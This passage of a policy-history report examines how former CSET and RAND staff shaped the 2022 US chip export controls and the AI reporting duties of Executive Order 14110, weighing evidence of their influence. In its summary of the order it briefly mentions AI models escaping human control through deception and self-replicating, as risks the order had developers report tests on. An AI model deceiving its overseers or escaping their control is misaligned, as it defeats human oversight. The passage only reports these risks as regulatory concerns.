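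In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz requested the names of everyone at RAND whom another organisation had paid for their work there since January 2021. He also noted that Matheny sat on the board of Horizon, which places fellows at RAND. RAND's public donor list, updated in October 2026, covers gifts of $100,000 or more but does not match them to studies or salaries. RAND could publish which gifts funded which studies and salaries without revealing anything about its classified work, and outsiders could then compare the questions donors paid for with the ones government clients chose.

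## What placed staff contributed to the chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and from much of the equipment needed to make them. These controls are the best-documented case of influence by government staff who came from a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, both formerly of CSET, worked on the controls at the National Security Council (NSC). Their former colleague Saif Khan had been publishing proposals for such controls since 2019. But many others in Washington wanted to restrict China's chip industry, so CSET's influence has to be distinguished from theirs.

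### What the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking tools to the goods that need a licence for export to China. The bureau would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning exporters should expect a refusal. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the same month, describes the licence requirement as a ban in practice. The requirement applied to every buyer in China, including American companies running data centres there.

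A chip needed a licence only if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second test limited the rule to chips built for data centres. Developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips that must constantly pass results to each other, so slow connections hold up the whole system. A chip in a games console works alone and doesn't need fast connections, so it didn't require a licence. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both tests.

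The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so a designer could avoid it by making a chip that failed one. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers the H800, which kept most of the processing power of its best chip but had slower connections. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* notes that the H800 remained legal until October 2023.

BIS also restricted chips made outside the United States. Its "foreign direct product" rules let the government control foreign-made items produced with American technology or software. Because every advanced chip factory depends on American tools, a Chinese company could no longer design a powerful AI chip and pay TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, to make it. BIS applied a stricter version of the rules to 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List of restricted buyers, some of which it had linked to supercomputers for nuclear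 weapons research.

The limits on chipmaking tools depended on what the tools could make. The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometres, and smaller numbers are more advanced. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that the limits covered tools for making logic chips, which do calculations, at 14 nanometres and below, and tools for two kinds of memory chip above set levels of density. CSIS puts the line for logic chips at 16 nanometres, because the rule referred to a type of transistor that most manufacturers adopted at about that point. BIS's default was to deny licences for Chinese-owned factories, but it judged applications from foreign-owned factories in China case by case. It also restricted parts that Chinese companies could use to build their own chipmaking tools.

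American citizens, residents and companies now needed a licence to help produce advanced chips in China, even if they didn't know what the chips were for. Earlier rules mostly applied only to people who knew they were contributing to a weapon or another forbidden use. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research had made this hard to know. The provision hurt Chinese factories quickly because engineers from the American toolmakers often fix and adjust the machines on site. Estevez said he wanted to reach the people making decisions and working on production lines, and was not "trying to go after the billing clerk".

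The rule did not restrict China's production of older chips, at 28 nanometres and above, which go into products such as washing machines. BIS also issued a temporary licence for some work in China on goods meant for other countries, to limit disruption to supply chains. The tool restrictions took effect on 7 October, the limits on American personnel on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October. BIS invited comments only after publishing the rule.

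### From a moving limit to a fixed one

The United States had long allowed China to buy chip technology that was at least a couple of generations behind the most advanced. Under that policy, each American advance made slightly older equipment safe to sell. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned this approach in a speech on 16 September 2022, saying that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in some technologies. Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), a law firm's briefing, treats the speech as a preview of the October rule.

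The rule carried out the new policy by setting the limits. At the CNAS event, Paul Scharre asked whether the threshold for chips would rise as technology improved. Estevez replied that the government expected to keep it where it was. If the threshold stayed there, the gap between the chips Americans could buy and those Chinese buyers could get would widen with each new generation.

The rule was even harsher for some Chinese companies. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, had only recently begun mass production at 14 nanometres, and BIS cut its factory off from American equipment, including older models. CSIS concluded that the government now wanted to push Chinese technology below its current level, and described parts of the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". Sullivan preferred the phrase "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict controls on a few military technologies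 and open trade in the rest (*Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025). Both descriptions fit, because the rule covered a small part of the chip trade but restricted that part severely.

### What CSET had proposed

Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, concluded that China's chip industry depended most on foreigners for photolithography, the process of using light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced machines, and only ASML and Nikon of Japan made the next most advanced. Khan expected that without these machines and other advanced tools from the United States and Japan, China would eventually be unable to make anything better than 90-nanometre chips.

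The United States and its allies already required licences for many lithography machines, but officials often granted them. Khan suggested in an endnote that they could refuse most or all applications through "presumptive denial". He took no firm position on whether they should, because the toolmakers would lose money and China might retaliate. He thanked his colleague Helen Toner and Jeff Alstott, later of RAND, for their comments.

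In January 2021, the month Biden took office, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) set out eight groups of options and a decision tree for choosing between them. It drew on several other CSET papers, including Khan's work with Carrick Flynn, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson. Khan recommended that the United States and its allies first deny China the tools and materials for making advanced chips, so that it would have to keep importing the chips. They could then use this dependence to stop Chinese buyers from using the chips in dangerous ways. If the first step failed, they could try to slow China's chip designers instead.

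Khan also compared limits on tools at 45, 28, 16 and 5 nanometres. The 45-nanometre limit was the boldest, and the 5-nanometre limit would have had little effect. He thought a limit of 28 or 16 nanometres would work better over time. He estimated that toolmakers would lose $6.3 billion in gross margin over two years with a 28-nanometre limit, but only $920 million with a 16-nanometre one. Chips just outside the 28-nanometre limit would cost 13 times as much to use as the best available, compared with five times for those just outside the 16-nanometre limit. BIS chose a limit close to Khan's 16-nanometre option.

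| Measure | Khan's proposal | The October 2022 rule | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Presume denial for Chinese factories, ideally below 28 or 16 nm | Presumed denial for Chinese factories, at about 16 nm | Close |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt existing ones that obey the controls | Case-by-case review | Close |
| Servicing of tools | Control technical data, which would stop repairs | Licence for American personnel and companies | Same aim, different method |
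| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Control key parts of lithography machines | Controlled a wider range of parts | Rule went further |
| Chips made abroad with American tools | Control them, but use the power sparingly | Controlled AI and supercomputer chips | Close |
| Sales of AI chips | Deny the state, the military and abusers of human rights, and allow civilian use | Presumed denial for every buyer in China | Rule went much further |
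| Large purchases of cloud computing | Check customers and require licences if necessary | No equivalent | Not adopted |
| Cooperation with allies | Act jointly or not at all | Acted alone at first | Departed from advice |

The controls on tools follow Khan's plan closely, even in details that another author might have handled differently, such as refusing licences to Chinese factories while sparing foreign-owned ones. Khan also explained how the government could use the foreign direct product rule to reach chip factories around the world.

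Khan wrote that controls on chips themselves should be "narrowly tailored", with sales "broadly permitted for peaceful, commercial uses". He feared that broad controls would do severe and irreparable harm to American chip companies, which earned much of their income in China. BIS partly addressed this concern by restricting only the most powerful AI chips, a small share of the market. But it went against his advice by refusing to allow sales of those chips to civilian as well as military buyers.

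Khan had proposed a milder policy for AI chips. Sellers would report who bought them and how many, and governments would then act only against buyers who used AI unsafely, unethically or for military purposes. BIS imposed a general ban without first requiring these reports.

Khan thought that controls without allies would fail, because China could buy the same goods from someone else. But Estevez said that foreign competitors couldn't immediately replace the tools BIS restricted first, because only American companies made those 11 or so types. He also called the rule a "down payment" that would show the Netherlands and Japan that the United States was prepared to bear some of the cost. Khan had similarly suggested in 2021 that American controls might persuade the Dutch and Japanese to control their own tools.

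### Who worked on the controls

Chhabra was the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. A week before the rule came out, he discussed the administration's plans at a public Brookings event, transcribed as *Global China* (2022). Commerce had recently written to Nvidia and AMD to stop them selling their best chips to China, and Chhabra hinted that a general rule would follow. He explained that the restrictions combined computing power with connection speed, as the October threshold did. He also said he had spoken by phone with an important ally about technology controls that morning.

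The transcript is good evidence that Chhabra participated, because he spoke before anyone knew whether the policy would succeed and had no reason to claim credit for it. He attributed the strategy to Sullivan. The transcript shows that Chhabra understood the details and took part in the diplomacy, but not who first suggested the rule.

In December 2024, Buchanan told CSIS that the idea for the controls came from a group that included himself, Chhabra and Chris McGuire, another official, who isn't one of the CSET alumni described earlier. He said they believed that AI would matter greatly for national security and that computing power was central to AI, and they saw that the United States and its allies controlled the supply of advanced chips. Buchanan gave "a ton of credit" to Sullivan and the president for listening to "a bunch of tech folks" before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject.

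Buchanan had an interest in how the story was told, since the controls were among the administration's best-known decisions and he was about to leave office. But he took no personal credit for persuading the Dutch and Japanese to join, left the chipmaking tools to other experts, and said he hadn't worked on that month's new controls on memory chips. Someone trying to exaggerate his influence would probably have claimed more. His account also fits his argument, made before he entered government, that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI.

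The controls on tools are the part of the rule that most resembles Khan's work, and Buchanan left that part to others. Khan's role is therefore important, but it is poorly documented. His biographies give no dates for his time at the NSC, and Buchanan didn't mention him. Khan's papers could have influenced the rule even if he had no part in drafting it, because Chhabra and Buchanan had been his colleagues.

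Matheny's role is also unclear. He left the White House four months before the rule appeared, but Estevez later said that officials had worked on it "for a while", so Matheny may well have been involved in the early stages. His clearest contribution was bringing Buchanan into the White House.

Estevez's account in October 2022 gave more weight to his own department. He had told Congress in July that BIS was reviewing its China policy, and he presented the rule as part of that review. He said BIS had a skilled legal and regulatory staff, other departments took part in its decisions, and he asked his team every week what to control next. He said nothing to suggest that research by CSET, whose advisory board he joined in 2025, had inspired the rule.

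The two accounts are compatible, because White House staff can propose a policy and win the president's support while a department works out how to write it into law. Estevez thought the rule might be the most complex BIS had ever issued, and a few NSC staff could hardly have written it without BIS. Drafts and emails from 2021 and 2022 would show which provisions came from which office.

### Would it have happened anyway?

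The Trump administration had already developed much of the policy. It pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines to China, and the Dutch declined to renew the company's export licence in 2019. That same year, the administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei kept buying chips from foreign factories, so in 2020 the administration expanded the foreign direct product rule to stop it. TSMC complied, which showed that the United States could control chips made in Taiwan. SMIC also faced some restrictions, though Khan described them as permissive.

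Khan discussed all of this in 2021, so he was partly generalising from measures the government had already tried. CSIS notes that the October rule used much the same methods as the action against Huawei. Career officials at BIS would have known these methods whether or not they had read anything by CSET. The similarity between Khan's papers and the rule is therefore weaker evidence of his influence than it first appears, because both drew on earlier government measures.

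Earlier failures may also explain why the government ignored Khan's advice to allow civilian sales. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end chips to a Chinese military university. According to CSIS, the university got them anyway through shell companies and used them in new supercomputers. Officials who had seen this had good reason to doubt they could separate civilian buyers from military ones. CSET's papers can't explain this part of the rule, since Khan recommended the opposite.

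The National Security Commission on AI, an official body chaired by Eric Schmidt, is another possible source of the controls. Its final report in March 2021 urged the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chips and to work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China advanced lithography machines. But Matheny served on the commission while running CSET, so it was not independent of the think tank. Sullivan also abandoned the policy of keeping a two-generation lead, which the commission had recommended, in 2022.

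Sullivan was essential. He had the authority to take the idea to the president, and his speech announced the principle behind the rule. He could have reached the same view through intelligence reports or his own reading, but Buchanan's account suggests that Sullivan's staff brought him the argument about AI chips. Advisers often influence policy this way, and it is difficult to divide the credit between them and the officials they advise.

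Support for confronting China was also strong in Congress, among people with no apparent connection to effective altruism. In July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which subsidised American chip factories and barred recipients from expanding advanced production in China. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), both parties cheered the October controls and Republicans wanted more. Some restrictions on chipmaking tools would therefore probably have followed even if CSET had never existed. This support is weaker evidence that restrictions on AI chips would have followed too, because approving of a policy after its announcement is easier than designing it.

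Placed staff therefore probably made the most difference to the timing of the rule and its focus on AI. A few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, the government banned sales to China of the chips most useful for training large models. It could instead have kept restricting one Chinese company at a time, or tightened the controls on chipmaking tools and left Nvidia's sales alone. A good explanation for this choice is that a group of officials already regarded computing power as the key to AI. But nobody has shown that other officials would have chosen differently, and after ChatGPT many more people would have had the idea.

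| Grade | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Chhabra and Buchanan held NSC technology posts during the work on the rule | Strong: public biographies and transcripts from the time |
| Participation | Both worked on it | Strong for Chhabra, who discussed it in public beforehand; good for Buchanan, by his own account; thin for Khan and Matheny |
| Adoption | The rule used CSET's proposals | Moderate for tools, where Khan's plan is a close match but had common sources; poor for AI chips |
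| Counterfactual influence | Without them the controls would have come later or paid less attention to AI | Plausible, but it rests mainly on Buchanan's recollection |

Open Philanthropy's own influence was less direct, and none of these grades measures it. Its grants paid for the centre where Khan, Chhabra and Buchanan became colleagues, which also published Khan's papers.

### AI safety or military advantage

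BIS justified the rule almost entirely on military and human rights grounds. It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It did not mention the risk of an AI system escaping human control. Estevez said the government's actions were "purely about national security", and he listed sensors, radar and precision-guided weapons as uses for the restricted chips.

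Greg Allen, who interviewed Buchanan at CSIS, pointed out that a rule has to state its legal grounds but need not list every reason behind it. He asked whether the officials behind the controls had also been thinking about increasingly general AI models. Buchanan said he had long been convinced that such models were important for national security, but he refused to speak for his colleagues. He added that China's military use of American chips was undisputed and was "kind of all you need" to justify the policy.

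In September 2022, Chhabra mentioned large language models, along with weapons development, among the things other countries might use the chips for. This shows that the NSC was interested in advanced AI before ChatGPT, but one would expect the same from an official who worried only about China's military strength, since a more capable model would be more useful to an army.

Khan came closest to an argument about safety. His 2021 paper proposed controls on developers whose behaviour might start a "race to the bottom" in which everyone neglected precautions. He put this in a separate box on AI governance, and most of the paper was about military power, surveillance and supply chain security. The rule left out the part of his plan that depended most on safety, a distinction between careful and careless developers.

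There is strong evidence of a military motive for the controls but only weak evidence of a safety motive. Some of the officials may have had both. The choice of chips fits either motive, because the same hardware is best suited to training both dangerous models and militarily useful ones.

The controls fit poorly with Open Philanthropy's original reasons for funding CSET. In 2019 it warned that pursuing technological superiority too single-mindedly could feed an arms race. Three years later, former CSET staff helped implement a policy of keeping the largest possible lead over China. Khan believed that well-chosen controls would prevent arms races by keeping dangerous technology from spreading, but the controls may also have given China a stronger reason to race. In either case, it is hard to describe the policy as a plan that Open Philanthropy wrote and its grantees carried out.

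### The controls after 2022

The Netherlands and Japan later adopted their own restrictions on chipmaking tools. This brought the policy closer to Khan's original design, although he had wanted their agreement before the US acted. By June 2023 the administration was planning to restrict more chips, according to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023). In October 2023 BIS removed the test for connection speed and judged chips on their processing power and their processing power per unit of area. This closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the H800.

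Matheny, by then president of RAND, said that month that RAND's analysis had informed the new controls. If so, his influence on the policy continued after he left government. But "informed" could mean that officials adopted a threshold RAND had suggested, or only that they read a briefing. His claim also promoted the organisation he led. Without a dated RAND document that matches the new rule, it isn't evidence that officials adopted RAND's suggestions.

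In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Buchanan told CSIS that it had become vital for training large systems. By then the administration was also worried about chips reaching China through other countries. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reported that the administration might limit sales worldwide, with a focus on Southeast Asia and the Gulf. Buchanan had hinted at this a few days earlier, saying the government wanted to know where chips were going, who was using them and perhaps how many there were.

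The administration published its worldwide rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Just Security's *The Future of the AI Diffusion Framework* calls it Biden's most ambitious attempt to shape the future of AI. The framework divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could import, and China and other adversaries remained cut off.

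The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework, before companies had to comply with most of it. This removed the proposed limits on countries such as India and the Gulf states. The controls of October 2022 and the updates of 2023 and 2024 rested on separate rules and remained in place, so China still could not freely buy advanced chips or the tools to make them.

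In April 2025 the new administration tightened the controls on China by requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. It loosened them in August, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in return for a share of the revenue. In December President Trump said that China could buy the more powerful H200 on similar terms, and in January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for chips of that class with case-by-case review.

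The 2022 system that placed staff had helped build was still in place in late 2026, but under the next president the government was using it differently. Exporters still needed licences and the controls on chipmaking tools remained, but the government was now willing to license some chips much more powerful than the A100, which the original rule had banned. This abandoned the fixed floor that Estevez had described and brought back something like the old moving limit for chips.

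The change split Republicans and their allies. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* makes an "America First" case for banning all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. CNAS (2026) argued in May that factories couldn't make enough AI chips to meet demand, so every chip sold to China left one fewer for American companies and allies. Neither argument depends on fear of AI catastrophe.

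People still disagree about whether the controls worked. Testimony published by CSIS argues that without them the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China, and that two senior executives at Chinese AI companies have called the lack of advanced chips a problem. Critics point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones. It had reportedly trained on H800s, which were legal when the 2022 rule was the only one in force, so its success is better evidence of a gap in the first threshold than of a problem with chip controls in general. Smuggling is a more serious objection. TIME's *Biden AI Chip Export Restrictions* reports that China obtained thousands of banned chips through an international network. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) accepts the case for keeping advanced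 chips from China's military but argues that the H20 restrictions, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, weakened American companies and sped up China's efforts to replace them. China also retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, a risk Khan had judged manageable in 2021. The controls have probably slowed China's access to computing power, but it is less certain that the delay will last long enough to justify losing sales and encouraging Chinese chipmakers.

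## RAND's part in the 2023 executive order on AI

On 30 October 2023, a year after the chip controls, President Biden signed an executive order that dealt directly with the dangers Open Philanthropy feared, including AI models that evade human control. RAND acknowledges that its researchers helped the White House with the order. The dispute is about how much of the order they wrote and how much the White House would have written without them.

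### What companies had to report

Executive Order 14110 covered subjects from visas to civil rights, but the argument about RAND concerns section 4, on safety and security, especially section 4.2, in which Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the potential to seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Its examples of dangerous abilities are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

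A developer had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how it protected the training and the weights from attack. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance, the developer had to report any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, but it did not have to run any. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

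These duties applied only above certain thresholds, which Commerce could revise. They covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They also covered computing clusters that had fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster with that capacity would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

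Alstott (2023) told senators in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be several times larger than any before it, so the duties initially covered few models, if any. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls computing power "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", though an easy one to measure.

Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, contrasted this legal basis with the worries about discrimination and lost jobs that also drove the order. The contrast is weaker for section 4.2 than for the order as a whole, because the section's reports dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and theft. Still, a defence production law is an awkward basis for long-term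 oversight of commercial software.

The order separately used emergency economic powers to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules on cloud computing. American cloud companies would have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model on their machines, and their foreign resellers would have to check customers' identities.

### The accounts of RAND's role

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out the case against RAND in a letter to its president, Jason Matheny, on 13 September 2024. He wrote that Jeff Alstott, whom he identified by job title, and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4 of the order. Cruz took this from a December 2023 Politico article, so his letter is not independent confirmation. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable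 arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he ignored the order's thresholds when he described it as a way to monitor every company that even considers developing an AI model.

Cruz added, again citing Politico, that Matheny had openly admitted RAND's help and that a RAND spokesperson had described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. In September 2025, a RAND spokesperson gave another account in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked.

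Most of these claims can be true together. Matheny could acknowledge RAND's help without having done the work himself. RAND's recommendations could have been "initial" and still have arrived as pages of draft text, since drafting text is a natural way to advise on a rule. The accounts differ mainly on scale: "some provisions" suggests a modest contribution, while "substantial" drafts suggest a large one. If policymakers asked first, the work was technical assistance rather than advocacy. It is less clear whether that description fits the licensing plan that Alstott had sent to congressional staff by April.

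RAND's statement about Matheny is also narrow, since he led the organisation that supplied the advice. Fox quoted a 2017 speech in which Matheny told effective altruists that people in "fairly junior positions" in government could have great influence. The speech is good evidence that he wanted people who shared his concerns to work in government, but he gave it six years before the order, and it isn't evidence that he helped write the order.

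Other RAND staff seem not to have been involved. Sella Nevo, who ran RAND's Meselson Center on biological threats, told VentureBeat that neither he nor the centre had taken part directly or known about the order. He thought the centre's work hadn't affected the rules on security but might have influenced other parts indirectly. The claim that RAND drafted the order, if true at all, probably refers to a few people around Alstott.

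### Comparing Alstott's testimony with the order

Besides Politico's reporting, Cruz's main evidence was that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. Alstott gave that testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed the order.

Several of his ideas were already public. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published that July, discussed reports to regulators, outside audits, licensing and better security for models. It gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold and urged DNA synthesis companies to screen for dangerous sequences. That March, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), Matheny had asked senators to consider tracking where AI hardware went and what people used it for. Nevo pointed out that months before RAND's own report on securing model weights, AI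 companies had voluntarily committed to the White House to secure theirs.

| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did | Match | Earlier sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who is running very large computations | Required reports on much larger clusters; proposed checks on foreign cloud customers only | Partial | Matheny on tracking hardware; a January 2021 order on foreign cloud customers |
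| Make developers protect models from theft, perhaps above 10²⁶ operations | Made developers report their protections, above 10²⁶ operations | Same threshold, weaker duty | *Frontier AI Regulation*; the companies' commitments |
| Have outsiders assess models before, during and after training, and hold back unsafe ones | Made developers report their own test results | Weak | *Frontier AI Regulation* |
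| Create a safe harbour where companies and agencies can share safety problems | Created an advisory board on AI security, but no safe harbour | Very weak | *Frontier AI Regulation*, on voluntary disclosure |
| Make sellers of synthetic genes and of synthesis machines check their customers | Encouraged customer screening and tied federal research money to it | Partial | Existing federal guidance, which the order told officials to use |
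| Screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Called for screening standards, with no set length | Partial | *Frontier AI Regulation*; existing federal guidance |

Cruz was right that the order covered most of Alstott's subjects, but it reduced most of his requirements to reporting or encouragement. His boldest proposal would have let someone hold back an unsafe model, much as licensing would. Section 4 gave officials no such power, though it asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that could help people make weapons. RAND may have drafted something stronger and failed to get it adopted, in which case it influenced the drafts more than the final text.

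The numbers are mixed evidence of RAND's influence on the order. Alstott and the order both used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but *Frontier AI Regulation* had used that figure two months before him. Their thresholds for computing clusters were far apart. Alstott's ten thousand chips, at the speed that triggered the 2022 export controls, could perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, a thirtieth of the order's threshold. Even chips ten times as fast would reach only about a third of it. The order's lower threshold for biological models does not appear in Alstott's testimony. If RAND's drafts become available, the cluster and biology figures would be the most useful to check first, because they are harder to explain as borrowings from the public debate than the 10²⁶ figure is.

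Some of the earlier sources also have ties to RAND. Matheny's testimony was RAND's own work, and *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes him in a footnote on licensing. In 2021, Saif Khan of CSET had proposed checks on large buyers of cloud computing. The earlier publications therefore weaken the claim that Alstott's testimony was the source of section 4, but Open Philanthropy's grantees may still have helped to circulate the ideas. The rules on foreign cloud customers have a clearer independent origin, because they built on an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office.

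The influence may also have come through private advice rather than the hearing. Alstott may already have been advising the White House by September, and may have recommended in public what he had been discussing in private. In that case, the overlap would reflect his participation, and the testimony might not have persuaded anyone.

### How much the overlap proves

The match is weak evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone starts out thinking that RAND's advice is equally likely to have shaped most of section 4 or to have made little difference. If RAND shaped the section, a broad overlap with Alstott's testimony is very likely, say 90 percent. If RAND made little difference, the overlap is still fairly likely, say 60 percent, because White House staff could have found the same ideas elsewhere. Seeing the overlap should then raise this person's confidence that RAND shaped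 the section from 50 percent to only 60 percent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)).

The table compares this with two other kinds of evidence, again with made-up numbers.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if RAND shaped the section | Chance of finding it if RAND made little difference | Confidence afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad overlap, with the ideas already in circulation | 90% | 60% | 60% |
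| Broad overlap, with ideas nobody else had proposed | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| An earlier RAND draft whose distinctive wording reappears in the order | 50% | 1% | 98% |

The table assigns a matching draft only a 50 percent chance even if RAND was influential, because White House lawyers might have rewritten RAND's text beyond recognition. A thorough search that found no match would therefore lower confidence in RAND's influence only to about a third. The ratio between the two chances in each row matters more than the exact figures. It is 50 to 1 for the draft and 3 to 2 for the overlap that Cruz described.

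The six matching ideas were also connected to one another. *Frontier AI Regulation* had already brought several of them together, and a White House official who read about one would probably have met the others. All six were therefore more likely to match by accident than if they had been independent. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of matching, the chance of all six doing so would be one in a million. The order was also long enough to include many of the proposals then in circulation, which made overlap more likely still. Cameron Kerry of Brookings calls it the longest executive order in history.

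Cruz sought better evidence in his letter, asking for a detailed account of RAND's role and the names of everyone there who had worked on the order. He also asked for a list of meetings, according to Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). The records that the Washington Examiner obtained in 2026 don't provide that evidence, because they cover Ben Buchanan's hiring and pay rather than drafts of the order.

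### Who else shaped it

The White House spent months on AI before it drafted the order. Biden's science advisers focused on AI at two meetings and his Cabinet discussed it at two more, as Fortune (2023) reported. Biden also questioned technology executives and civil society advocates at several gatherings. His last review of the text with aides was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, recalled that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone".

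Barack Obama also helped, joining conversations at Biden's request with chief of staff Jeff Zients, Reed and the national security adviser, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months*. An Obama aide told Good Morning America that Obama had also contacted AI company leaders, advocates and academics. Buchanan, a former CSET researcher, was on the White House staff while RAND advised from outside, but this doesn't establish what he wrote.

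The drafters could also build on the companies' voluntary commitments. The companies had already promised to protect their model weights, so asking them to report how they did so was a fairly small step that would be hard for them to oppose.

Civil rights advocates had a different agenda. The order commits the government to "advancing equity and civil rights" and describes how AI has deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. It builds on the administration's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. None of Alstott's recommendations deals with these subjects, so the civil rights passages are evidence against accounts that credit RAND, or effective altruism, with the whole order.

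Given all this activity, the White House would very probably have issued an order on AI without RAND, and given the companies' commitments, the order would likely still have included some provision on model security. RAND's advice more plausibly affected the details of section 4, such as the reporting of computing clusters or the separate treatment of biological models, but even that is inferred from the expertise of RAND's staff and the reports of its drafts.

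### The objection to NIST's outside research

A related dispute began in December 2023 over NIST, which the order had made responsible for guidance on testing AI. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute and might pay outside organisations for research. On 14 December, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They were the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the leaders of two subcommittees. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists the signatories, who included Foushee.

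The members wanted to know how NIST would choose and oversee the research it paid for. They worried that the institute might fund outside groups whose work lacked transparency, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). The trade site DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) presented the letter as a challenge to RAND in particular, noting RAND's role in the executive order and ties to effective altruism.

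Both parties' leaders on the committee signed the complaint, so it is hard to dismiss as partisan. The members were asking about the quality of research NIST might buy in future, whereas Cruz's charge was about who had drafted the order. NIST could have met their concern by publishing how it chose among applicants, and RAND could still have competed for the money. Without such a process, an organisation that had advised on the order might be paid for research the order called for.

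### What remained after January 2025

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he issued a replacement aimed at removing barriers to American leadership in AI, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The revocation withdrew Biden's instruction, given less than fifteen months earlier, to require the reports in section 4.2.

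The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, as The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports. The centre continued to test advanced models by agreement with the companies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Fortune, 2026).

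On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Order 14409, published by the White House and in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The Congressional Research Service finds some of the order's tasks similar to those of 2023, but notes that it does not impose licensing. Biden's order required companies to submit reports but did not demand access to the models themselves, which Trump's order seeks on a voluntary basis.

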